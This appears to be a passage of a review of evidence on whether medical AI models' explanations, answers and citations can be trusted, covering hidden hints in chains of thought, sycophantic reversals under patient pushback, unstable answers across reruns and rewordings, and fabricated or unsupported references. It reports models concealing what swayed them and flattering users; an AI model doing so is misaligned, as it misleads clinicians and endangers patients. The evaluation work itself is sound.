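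The apparent source of the assertion also made a large difference. GPT-5.4's choice of the wrong option rose by 71 points when the assertion was attributed to an authority, by 53 when it was unattributed and by only 4 when it was attributed to the patient. However, *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* simulated consultations of several turns and found that patients with biased views substantially reduced the diagnostic accuracy of six models.

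Linzmayer and Elhadad also compared the open models' chains of thought with the responses that followed. Between 81% and 98% of the chains mentioned the misleading remark. For gpt-oss-120b, at least 94% of the chains did, but only 7% of the responses mentioned the bare assertion. The model writes its response to the user separately, after the chain, and can leave out what the chain contained.

With most leading commercial models, clinicians can read only the response in full. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the complete chain of thought, and any reasoning a product displays may be a summary rather than the original text. Ji and colleagues had to leave o4-mini-high out of their acknowledgement scores because it often gave no explicit reasoning.

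To estimate the effect of this, Linzmayer and Elhadad used another model, gpt-4.1-mini, to detect answers swayed by something other than the clinical evidence. They set it to flag only 5% of normal answers by mistake. It detected 78% of the swayed answers when given gpt-oss-120b's chains and at most 32% when given any model's responses. These figures are optimistic because they wrote gpt-4.1-mini's guidance after studying the same data. Without the guidance, it detected 46% from gpt-oss-120b's chains and no more than 18% from responses.

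Even a full chain of reasoning can pass on the influence of a remark it never mentions. The researchers selected 40 chains in which DeepSeek-R1 had reached the suggested wrong answer without mentioning the remark. They cut each chain at successive points, attached the first part to the original question without the remark, and had the model finish. When the remark had included fabricated evidence, the model became at least 50% likely to give the wrong answer about a third of the way through the typical chain. When the remark had only asserted the answer, this happened nearly three-quarters of the way through.

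### Biased reasoning about real patients' notes

Models also make errors when nobody has planted a hint. In *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer questions about real cancer patients and write out its reasoning. They developed a list of error types from 600 responses about breast and pancreatic cancer, then applied it to 822 responses about prostate cancer. The overall error rate was 23.1%.

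Two of the most common errors are named after human psychological biases. Anchoring bias meant putting too much weight on a single piece of information, and confirmation bias meant failing to check whether information was appropriate for the answer. Among 487 treatment and testing recommendations, those with reasoning errors deviated more often from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American alliance of cancer centres. Anchoring bias, confirmation bias and the omission of relevant information were especially common among recommendations that reviewers considered potentially harmful.

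These labels describe the written reasoning and don't show what swayed the model. Kenaston and colleagues didn't insert anything to sway GPT-4, and they removed the assessment and plan from the prostate notes, so they didn't test whether the model would defer to another doctor's conclusion. GPT-4 is also an old model now.

An expert can find an error in the text, though, unlike a hint that the text never mentions. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a model that assumed HIV from two drugs on a patient's list, co-trimoxazole and valaciclovir, and settled on Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV. Doctors also give both drugs to prevent infection after chemotherapy or a transplant, so a specialist who read the reasoning could spot the unsupported step. Other models are less reliable at finding such errors. In the study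 by Kenaston and colleagues, the best automated reviewer matched the human label for only 44% of the faulty responses.

### When the case includes an image

A model's explanation of an X-ray can seem to describe the image when it actually follows the accompanying text. *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, a report from the Radiological Society of North America, describes how a University of Toronto team tested 10 models on four-option radiology questions. Adding a misleading statement in a confident, expert-like tone to the prompt cut average accuracy from 84.8% to 63.7% on text-only questions and from 59.5% to 14.6% on questions with images. Failing to read the images would only have reduced accuracy to the 25% expected from guessing, so the misleading statement had drawn the models to wrong options.

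Warnings in the prompt helped only partly. An instruction to identify and disregard misleading cues recovered 15.8 points on the image questions, and a worked example of the error recovered 24.9. The team measured the models' answers, not their explanations, so the results don't show whether the models acknowledged the misleading statement.

Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, examined the explanations of six models that accept both images and text. They made controlled changes to chest X-rays and the accompanying text. Changes to the text shifted the explanations more than changes to the image did. Commercial models scored 25.0% for attributing their answers to the right cause and open models scored 1.4%, even though some open models matched the commercial ones on accuracy.

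Moll and colleagues also found that an explanation could acknowledge an inserted cue without being grounded in the case. They checked their scoring against the judgements of four radiologists. Agreement was strong on attribution (0.67, where 1 is perfect) but weak on whether the explanation's tone of confidence was appropriate (0.09). The low attribution scores therefore deserve more weight than the method's results on tone.

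### When an unfaithful explanation is still useful

Barez and colleagues describe a model that copies a correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook knowledge. The explanation is unfaithful, but it helps a doctor understand and verify the diagnosis, so a clinician might argue that the answer's origin doesn't matter as long as the reasons for it are good. Barez and colleagues object that such an explanation may also encourage too much trust and hide systematic errors.

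The reply holds when the stated reasons are enough to determine the answer and the clinician can check all of them, as with age and weight for the apixaban patient's 2.5 mg dose. Those reasons would still justify the dose if the model had copied it from a colleague's note.

An explanation can be true in every detail and still support the wrong answer. "Creatinine is below 1.5" is true of the same patient, but it doesn't justify 5 mg, because age and weight already meet two criteria for a lower dose. A doctor who checks only the stated value would miss this, though one who knows the rule would notice. The problem is more likely in diagnosis than in dosing, since most diagnoses depend on weighing many findings. A swayed model can list four real findings in favour of the suggested disease and omit the one that rules it out. To catch the omission, the doctor has to work through the case again,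 which is the effort the explanation was supposed to save.

Doctors also rationalise, but Barez and colleagues give two reasons to ask more of a model. People in critical fields are subject to other checks, such as official documents and licensing, and training can, deliberately or not, teach a model to conceal what drives its output.

The reply also fails when a doctor wants a second opinion, because the model's agreement is much weaker evidence if the doctor's own view produced it. ChatGPT-5's results in the hint test give a rough idea of the difference. Suppose a doctor is 70% sure of a diagnosis. If the doctor asks without naming it and the model gives the same diagnosis, the doctor can be about 96% sure, assuming that the model is right 91% of the time and that its errors are unrelated to the doctor's. If the doctor names the diagnosis first, the model will agree almost always when the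 diagnosis is right and 74% of the time when it is wrong, so agreement raises the doctor's confidence only to about 76%. A tentative opinion would probably sway a model less than a flat statement of the answer, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

Doctors can partly avoid swaying the model by asking their question before they give their own view, but they can't as easily keep it from seeing a diagnosis that colleagues have already copied through the patient's notes.

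## Do the answer and its reasons survive repetition and rephrasing?

A clinician usually asks a model a question once. If a colleague asking about the same patient would have received different advice, or the same advice for a different reason, the reply is weak support for a decision.

Suppose an 82-year-old with atrial fibrillation weighs 75 kg and has a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL. Age and creatinine each meet a dose-reduction criterion on the apixaban label, so the right dose is 2.5 mg twice daily. Only some changes to the question should alter this advice.

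| Kind of change | Example | Correct dose afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt again | None | 2.5 mg |
| Paraphrase | "aged 82" for "82-year-old" | 2.5 mg |
| Units or order | Creatinine as 141 µmol/L, or listed before the age | 2.5 mg |
| Typing errors or tone | "creatinne 1.6", or an anxious message | 2.5 mg |
| Challenge without new facts | "Are you sure? That seems low." | 2.5 mg |
| Challenge with a new fact | "The lab has corrected the creatinine to 1.2." | 5 mg |
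| Changed clinical fact | Creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL, or 124 µmol/L | 5 mg |

Wherever the dose should stay the same, so should the reasons, which are age and creatinine.

A system that recommended 2.5 mg for everyone would be useless, yet it would pass every test in which the dose should stay the same. Systems should therefore be required to keep the same advice and reasons when nothing clinical has changed, and to change them when a decisive fact changes. The paired medication-safety questions of Hou and colleagues test the second part of this requirement.

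### Running the same prompt again

The same prompt can produce different replies because the software usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. Replies can vary even at the lowest setting, partly because rounding errors depend on how many requests the computer processes together.

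*Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models file the same clinical orders when a task is repeated. It used MedAgentBench, in which a model looks up patients in a simulated record system and orders tests and drugs. Two small open models attempted 50 tasks five times each, at two temperatures. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama-3.1-8B filed an order at least once in 43 tasks, and in all 43 its orders differed between runs. In 26 tasks, it filed an order on some runs and none on others. In 28, the runs that filed orders differed in a code, value, dose or other clinical content.

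The benchmark's pass-or-fail mark often hid these differences. In 22 of the 43 tasks, it gave every run the same failing mark. Lowering the temperature to 0.05 helped, but orders still differed in 11 of the 21 tasks where the model filed any. These rates may not apply to larger models.

Current frontier models also vary between runs. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested an instruction meant to stop models from answering too confidently when a case lacks information. Across five runs of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the label on an individual result stayed the same in only 68% of cases, though some of this variation may come from the model that graded the replies. The instruction's average benefit was large in every run, so a hospital looking only at averages would miss the variation that matters to a doctor who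 sees a single run for one patient.

Average scores can also change when the same test is repeated. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), an evaluation of how well models support clinical claims with exact quotations, ran every test three times. On one measure, GPT-5.4-mini scored 60.3%, 68.8% and 66.7%.

### Six models, ten runs and three paraphrases

Bolla and colleagues measured repetition, rewording and the effect of cited facts on the same questions. Six models answered 150 questions from MedQA. Each reply contained reasoning, a list of key clinical concepts, an answer and a confidence score. The main measures all run from 0 to 1 in practice:

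- **Explanation stability** is the average similarity of the reasoning across ten runs at a temperature of 0.7. Software converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares all 45 pairs.
- **Answer consistency** is the share of the ten runs that give the same answer.
- **Concept overlap** is the number of key concepts two runs share, divided by the number of different concepts in both lists together.
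- **Answer stability** is the share of three paraphrases that get the same answer as the original question.
- **Causal faithfulness** is the share of cited concepts whose removal from the question changes the answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Explanation stability | Answer consistency | Concept overlap | Answer stability | Causal faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
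| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

Answer stability ranged from 0.49 to 0.90. Concept overlap was very low for every model. Two runs that each cite five concepts and share one have an overlap of 1/9, or 0.11, so a typical pair of runs shared at most about one concept.

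Answer consistency correlated negatively with causal faithfulness (–0.466) across 900 combinations of model and question. The more reliably a model repeated its answer, the less often removing a cited concept changed it. Causal faithfulness was also lower for correct answers (0.212) than for wrong ones (0.398). Bolla and colleagues suggest that a model that always gives the same answer may be using a stable shortcut rather than stable reasoning.

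The correlation has simpler explanations. Redundant evidence alone could produce it, since it makes answers consistent and hides the effect of removing any one piece. Random variation between runs could also produce it. If a model gives its usual answer to a question 70% of the time, two runs of the identical question will differ at least 42% of the time. If the researchers sampled answers the same way in their removal test, many such differences would count as evidence that the removed concept mattered. A question that always gets the same answer would produce no such differences. The study reports no comparison with asking the unedited question again.

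The worked example describes a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel leaving the heart, and GPT-4o-mini correctly predicts low parathyroid hormone. Two of the concepts that the researchers "removed" and counted as causal are DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. Both are conclusions that do not appear in the case as quoted, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted, and if they deleted nothing, the changed answers were due to chance.

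The paraphrases have a similar problem. GPT-4o-mini wrote them, and Bolla and colleagues list validation by clinicians as future work. One paraphrase of the newborn's case gives the weight as 7 lb 10 oz instead of 3,466 g, which fairly tests whether a change of units affects the answer, and the answer stayed the same. Another seems to add a finding, low-set ears. A third replaces the small jaw and cleft palate with "distinct facial features", and it was the only one that changed the answer. Bolla and colleagues describe the clinical content as identical, but a doctor who received only the vaguer description might also answer differently.

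Even so, the differences between models are probably meaningful, because all six received paraphrases of the same questions. MedGemma kept 90% of its answers when the questions were reworded, while OpenBioLLM kept about half. But OpenBioLLM also gave inconsistent answers to identical prompts, so rewording explains only part of its instability.

Measures of whether the reasons stay the same are harder to interpret. Concept overlap can treat "cardiac anomalies" and "congenital heart defect" as different concepts, so it may exaggerate how much the reasons changed. Explanation stability can understate the change. Two explanations of an apixaban dose could get a high similarity score because they discuss the same patient and drug, even though one cites weight and the other cites kidney function. A better test would match each stated reason to a specific fact in the case, then check whether the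 same facts recur.

### Rewordings with checked meaning

Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, took more care over the paraphrases. They used GPT-4o-mini to reword each of 200 medical questions in ten ways. They kept a rewording only if at least two of three language models trained to judge logical implication found that it and the original question implied each other. This removed 224 of the 2,000 rewordings, and further checks by two other models and a clinician left 1,761.

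The researchers tested 16 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They read the answers from the models' probabilities, so random sampling couldn't affect the results. On average, the models changed their answers for 7% to 17% of the rewordings. But for 15% to 37% of the questions, at least one rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. The second range matters more to a hospital, because its staff will phrase the same question in many ways.

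Reframing the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday language caused the most problems, while abbreviations and switches between active and passive voice caused fewer. Medical training didn't consistently help. The rewording rules prohibited changes to numbers or units, so this study can't show whether a model treats 1.6 mg/dL and 141 µmol/L alike.

The most stable result came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the least accurate models. Rewording affected correctness on only 15% of the MedQA questions, but the model answered just 29% of the originals correctly. This measure counts a question as stable even if the model gets every version wrong.

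Larger models also fail on some rewordings. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) used a model trained to find difficult paraphrases of general factual questions. When GPT-5 had answered the original question correctly, a single paraphrase led it to a wrong answer 4.5% to 9.9% of the time, depending on the questions and the paraphrasing model. With several paraphrases of each question, at least one led to a wrong answer 12% to 26% of the time.

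Measuring accuracy alone can miss answers that change when a question is rephrased. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found that paraphrasing questions changed between 8% and 23% of the answers from four models that read pathology slides, with no detectable loss of accuracy.

### Tone, typing errors and layout

Patients and busy clinicians write messages that are messier than exam questions. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, made nine kinds of edit to messages about cancer care and posts from a medical forum. They added typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, changed the capitalisation, made the tone uncertain or colourful, and swapped or removed the patient's gender. They excluded conditions for which gender matters. They then had GPT-4 and three open models give advice, and extracted from it whether the patient should manage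 at home, see a clinician or receive a test or referral.

In this study, the researchers ran the original messages several times, a comparison missing from Bolla's, and counted only the changes beyond that ordinary variation. On average, advice on managing at home changed 7.3 percentage points more often after an edit. Colourful language had the largest effect (12.9 points), but typing errors (7.0) and extra spaces (6.4) also changed the advice.

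Some of the changes would have been harmful. Among cases with a clinician's label, edits raised the rate of wrongly switching to home care by 4.1 percentage points. When the edits added extra spaces, errors were about 7 percentage points more common for female patients than for male patients.

The same objection applies to the edits to tone as to Bolla's paraphrases. Adding "maybe" to a report of chest pain can make the symptom less certain, which a doctor might reasonably take into account. Extra spaces don't add that kind of information, so the result for them is the clearest evidence of a fault. But all four models are old, and newer ones may handle untidy text better.

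In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared four models of the same generation with 36 medical students on 800 versions of cases. They conclude that edits to gender and tone affected the models more than the students. They measured stability by mutual information, which reflects how well the answer to the original case predicts the answer to the edited one. But a model that always gives the same answer scores zero, because the original answer then adds nothing to the prediction. The models almost never recommended managing at home, so a low score for that recommendation doesn't prove they were unstable.

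The students changed their recommendations about 20% more than the models did when GPT-4 had turned a case into a conversation or a summary. They also became more likely to recommend home care. These changes weren't necessarily mistakes, because a summary may leave out or play down something important.

### When the user pushes back

A follow-up challenge tests whether a model keeps its advice when the user objects but offers no new clinical facts. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. To separate sycophancy from random variation, a test needs a neutral follow-up for comparison.

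In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), nine models each diagnosed 1,391 cases, then answered three more messages from a simulated patient. Some patients insisted on a particular wrong diagnosis, while others only expressed doubt or asked a neutral question.

On average, the models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations and moved to some other diagnosis in another 19.5%. Doubt alone changed the leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations. Even when a model had given its first diagnosis the highest confidence score, it abandoned that diagnosis after doubt 26.7% to 93.5% of the time, depending on the model. After a neutral question, seven of the nine models did so at most 11.4% of the time.

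The two recent commercial models did better, but when the patient suggested a plausible wrong diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 5 still changed its leading diagnosis in 29.5% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 41.5%. They adopted the suggested diagnosis in only 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations, respectively, so a test that measured only agreement with the patient would have missed most of the changes. Both models lost about 12 points of accuracy on the MedQA cases. The researchers had turned off extended reasoning, which might have altered the results.

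*Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge* found a much lower rate, 7.1%, across five models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, with individual models ranging from 2.4% to 15.3%. It used only cases with a unanimous correct treatment at the start, which may have made the treatment easier to defend. Among the types of people objecting, medical students produced the highest rate, 19.3%, so the problem isn't limited to patients or users who claim authority.

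A test with only one objection can also miss unsafe advice that appears later in the conversation. In an example from *MedPRESS* (2026), a patient wants to take two products that both contain acetaminophen (paracetamol). The open model gpt-oss-120b gave safe advice for three turns, then accepted the unsafe plan after the patient cited outside material and challenged it directly.

A model's refusal to change its answer isn't a sign that the answer is correct. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) put four increasingly forceful objections to ten models. On biomedical questions with the answers yes, no or maybe, GPT-5 abandoned 88.4% of its correct answers but only 68.4% of its wrong ones. Only about 47% of the answers that survived all four objections were correct, compared with 70.9% of its initial answers. This may be partly because OpenAI's models tended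 to choose "maybe" and stick to it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't fit this pattern. It was more likely to abandon wrong answers than correct ones, though it kept only 15.5% of its answers overall. A good test should therefore include objections to both right and wrong answers, since a model that never changes its answer can't be corrected.

Models that write out their reasoning can still give in to pressure from a user. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026), which adjusts its sycophancy score for random instability, found that models trained to reason at length often rationalised a user's wrong suggestion when it was presented with authority. A clinician may then see the advice change, with new and plausible reasons, although nothing about the patient has changed.

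### What agreement can and cannot show

Repeated runs are good at exposing unstable answers. If the drug label gives a single correct dose for a patient and ten runs produce three different doses, at most one of them can be right, and the clinician should work out the dose independently. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence about whether the model is reliable. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 10% of runs, a set of ten runs will miss it about 35% of the time. A model that has learned a wrong rule, such as halving the dose for everyone over 80, will repeat the error in every run.

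Asking a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. In the study by Bolla and colleagues, MiniMax was scored correct on 128 of the 150 questions and MedGemma on 133, and they gave the same answer to 94%, or about 141. They can't both have been right on more than 128, so if the study scored agreement and correctness on the same answers, they shared a wrong answer on about 13 questions or more.

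Because the models often make the same errors, their agreement is much less informative than it looks. If their errors had been unrelated, an answer they agreed on would have been right about 99% of the time. Such answers were actually right at most 91% of the time, compared with 89% for MedGemma alone. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, but similar training data could also lead different models to the same wrong answer.

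Across all pairs of models, answers agreed 81.2% of the time, but the cited concepts overlapped by only 8.8%. Differences in wording account for an unknown part of that gap. Different reasons aren't always a problem, because two doctors can reach the same diagnosis from different findings. But two models can agree on an apixaban dose even when one explains it wrongly, so the explanations still need checking when the doses match.

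Models can also agree with one another while differing from clinicians. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, the models were unanimous about 14 percentage points more often than the students, but the students recommended managing at home far more often. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that ratings of preventive care varied less among models than among physicians. Disagreement among physicians is partly a safeguard, because a second doctor may notice what the first one missed, and a hospital gets much less of that protection from asking the same model twice.

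## Do the cited sources exist, and do they support the claims?

A clinician can open a cited source and compare it with the claim, which provides an outside check that agreement between models does not. Citations can fail in four ways. Suppose a model gives the two-of-three rule for halving the apixaban dose and cites a source for it.

| Failure | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | A trial report with a credible title that nobody published | Search the databases of published papers |
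| Its details are wrong | The right label, with a link to another drug's label | Compare the citation with the official record |
| It does not say what the model claims | A real apixaban trial that never mentions reducing the dose | Read the source |
| The model never used it | The right label, added after the model had answered from memory | Change the source and see whether the answer changes |

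A reader with enough time can find a missing source, a wrong link or an unsupported claim. But a citation can pass all three checks even if the model never used the source.

### Auditing an answer statement by statement

The best-known audit of medical citations is SourceCheckup, which Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. The researchers' own account, Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, describes how it works:

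1. A program writes medical questions like those people ask on health forums.
2. The model under test answers each question and lists its sources.
3. The program splits the answer into separate statements.
4. A language model compares each statement with the sources and judges whether they support it.

The judge can also make mistakes, so doctors made their own assessments, which backed the automated results.

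The audit covered seven models, 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of answers. GPT-4o with web search did comparatively well, but about 30% of its statements were still unsupported, and nearly half its answers were not fully supported. These models are now old, so the figures are a baseline for later results.

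The 30% of statements that lack support are concentrated in fewer than half of GPT-4o's answers, since just over half were fully supported. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of support, only about 3% of ten-statement answers (0.7^10) and 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported. If answers are of similar length, a clinician who checks one random statement in a flawed answer has about a 60% chance of finding it unsupported. One failed check is also a good reason to distrust the rest of that answer.

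The result of an audit depends on what counts as support. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), GPT-4.1 compared 200 claims from a research system for rare diseases with the abstracts the system cited. The abstracts directly stated 53% of the claims and contradicted 1%. For the rest, the abstracts were on the right topic but did not make the claim. One could report this as 99% of claims not contradicted or as 53% supported. The lower figure is the relevant one for a clinician verifying a dose, although the full papers may contain some of the claims missing from the abstracts.

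Some of the errors an audit reports can come from the audit itself. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its own first version, which had reported that 17.0% of citations in 50 surveys of language-model research could not be traced to a source. In *OpenBioRQ*, a test of models on open biomedical research questions, Jeong (2026) at first overcounted invented references more than tenfold because the checking program treated temporary database failures as missing papers.

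### Missing sources and wrong details

Models are most likely to invent references when they write them from memory. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. In 55.4% of the responses, the title matched no paper in any of the four databases searched. That average includes small and old models, but the rate was still 35.3% for the five models released in 2026.

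Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined to give a reference 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of the references it gave. A model should decline when it doesn't know a source, but a hospital comparing products needs both fabrication rates.

The models also named real papers more often than they got every detail right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a real title with a working identifier in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses, respectively, but every detail was correct in only 54.6% of responses from Opus and 19.9% of those from Sonnet. When there were errors, the model had typically given the right first author and invented the co-authors. A clinician can still find the paper despite that mistake, but a wrong identifier is more of a problem. For example, one model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue in heart disease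 with the database number of an orthodontics paper.

These rates may be higher than they would be in ordinary use. For 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that the researchers removed was itself a fabricated one found in the published literature, so there may be no real paper that fits the passage.

Seifi and Seyfi (2026) also switched web search off in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*. They asked three models for ten recent references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and strokes. Two specialists checked all 300 references and found that 28.3% were fabricated and 55.0% had some error. DeepSeek-V3 fabricated 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 fabricated 27% and Grok-4 fabricated 50%. One topic was how to reverse the effects of apixaban and other drugs in its class when a patient bleeds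 into the brain. Of the 30 references on that topic, 11 had an error, including five that were fabricated.

A missing identifier was a warning sign, since 54% of the fabricated references had none, compared with 26% of the others. But three of the 85 fabricated references had an identifier that led to a real publication, so a working identifier doesn't prove a reference is genuine.

Models are much more likely to cite real sources when they can search the web. In the early version of SourceCheckup, four of five models often gave invalid links, but the fifth, which searched first, did not have this problem. Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026), in *Trust, truth and transparency*, put common patient questions about surgery to nine consumer chatbots in August 2025. Five invented no references, while Grok 3 invented 34% of its references. Grok 4 was among the five, with about 180 genuine references,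 although it fabricated half of its references in the neurocritical care test. Sidhu and colleagues report no restriction on web search, and access to it probably explains much of the difference. Sources on the symptoms of appendicitis are also easier to find than recent papers on brain injury.

A general chatbot with web search available can still get references wrong. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, asked 350 questions based on orthopaedic guidelines and let the chatbot decide when to search. Of its 2,736 references, 7.1% were classed as fabricated, a category that included papers missing from PubMed, the main database of biomedical research. 49.3% of the references were correct in every detail, and 8% of the answers had every reference fully correct.

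Tools built for clinicians do much better on this measure. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, gave OpenEvidence 150 prompts and examined all 4,979 citations in its answers. They confirmed no fabricated references and found attribution errors in three abstracts. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, a smaller comparison about a birth defect of the penis, reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations but classified 13 of DeepSeek's 39 as fabricated.

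A system that fetches documents can copy the title, authors and link from the database instead of having the model write them. Topaz and colleagues recommend this design. Software can also check that a reference exists, so a hospital could reasonably require a product to check each reference before displaying it.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

Lotan and colleagues did not test whether OpenEvidence's sources support its claims. Jeong's results suggest that models can cite real sources that don't support their claims far more often than they fabricate sources. The study, which Jeong intended as a test of research assistance rather than clinical advice, gave three open models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) tools for searching the biomedical literature. Only 0.7% of the 4,863 citations were fabricated, but 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claim.

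In one case, a model generated the claim that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91% effective against symptomatic illness. The figure is roughly correct and the trial name is right, but the citation led to an eye study with no mention of a vaccine.

The 15.9% rate comes from a language model that read each paper's title and abstract. Reading the full text of a sample gave almost the same rate, 16.1%, so the use of abstracts doesn't explain the result. But a second model gave an overall rate of 10.6%, and people without medical expertise who checked some of the citations flagged fewer still. The true rate will remain uncertain until specialists have checked a sample.

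Jeong also had a language model write reference answers to the questions. Nearly all the papers cited in those answers exist, but about 74% of the citations do not support the claims they are attached to. A hospital shouldn't use model-written answers as the standard for a citation test unless someone has checked their sources.

There is less evidence on whether OpenEvidence's sources support its claims than on whether those sources exist. The systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* covered 11 studies and noted interpretation errors even where the citations were accurate. For a study in a clinical pharmacy journal, Paije Wilson and four colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked the platform questions about drug treatment. They found inaccuracies in how it summarised its sources, according to *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from Wisconsin's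 health librarians (WHSLA).

These findings show that such errors happen in a tool for clinicians, but not how often. The errors are also harder to notice than an invented paper. If a model cites the real apixaban label but wrongly states that one criterion is enough to halve the dose, the link opens the official document, and a clinician in a hurry may not check further. Showing the exact sentence from the label next to the claim would make this mistake easier to spot.

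### Google's AI Overviews

The largest recent audit of whether cited sources support the claims examined a consumer product, Google's AI Overviews, which are summaries written by its Gemini model that appear above the ordinary search results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected overviews in September 2026 for 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, for example, the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

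A program called HallOumi compared 12,175 statements with the pages they cited and classified 47.1% as supported. To check the program, people coded 100 statements by hand and judged 67 to be supported. HallOumi classified only 54 as supported, so the researchers corrected the overall figure.

The correction uses HallOumi's acceptance rates on statements that human coders had also checked. HallOumi accepted 51 of the 67 statements that the coders considered supported (76.1%) and wrongly accepted 3 of the other 33 (9.1%). If *s* is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi should accept 0.761*s* + 0.091(1 − *s*) of all statements. Setting this equal to 0.471 gives *s* ≈ 56.7%. Because the coders checked only 100 statements, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%. The coders also had no clinical training.

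The corrected figure still excludes 4,996 factual statements that had no citation. If these count as unsupported, the share of factual statements that are supported falls to about 40%. An audit that counts only cited statements would reward a product for citing less. Overviews were also more likely to lack citations when the question was complex or a poor answer could do serious harm.

These rates can't be applied to OpenEvidence or similar tools, because AI Overviews draw on the open web, including many commercial health sites, and serve a general audience.

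### Citations added after the answer

A model can also answer from memory and then cite whichever document seems to match. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. By their definition, a citation is faithful only if the document supports the statement and influenced it. Software that searches for sources only after writing the answer can't meet this condition. In retrieval-augmented generation, the model has the documents while it writes, so its citations can be faithful, but it may not use the documents. In their experiment with general questions, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

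Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model answered each question from five passages and cited one of them for each sentence of its answer. The researchers then copied four words of the answer into a passage the model had not cited and asked the question again.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model then gave the same answer but cited the altered summary, although the article was still available.

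Citations moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% in a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also compared each result with what the model cited when they added no words, and found that one version of the test was meaningless. That version produced rates of 79% to 90% only because it used passages that the model was already citing for something else. Wallat and colleagues made no such comparison, so their 57% may overstate the problem.

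Another weakness of the test is that citing the cartoon summary is not entirely unreasonable once it contains the words "Heath Ledger plays the". The result doesn't prove that the model had ignored the article when it first answered, but it is good evidence that matching words can determine where a citation goes. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) provides similar evidence from models' internal workings. It found that the decision to cite depends on many components, which start by matching the document to the question. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises that work as showing that this decision is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

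Whether the model used the source it cites matters most when the evidence changes. A hospital that adds the latest apixaban label to a system's documents expects the advice to follow it. A model that relies on its training data instead could omit a new warning and still cite the new label. An audit of the answer's statements could miss the omission, because the label might support everything the answer does say. To check, the hospital could give a trial copy of the system an edited label, with a warning added or removed, and see whether the advice changes.

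### Why supported statements can be wrong and unsupported ones right

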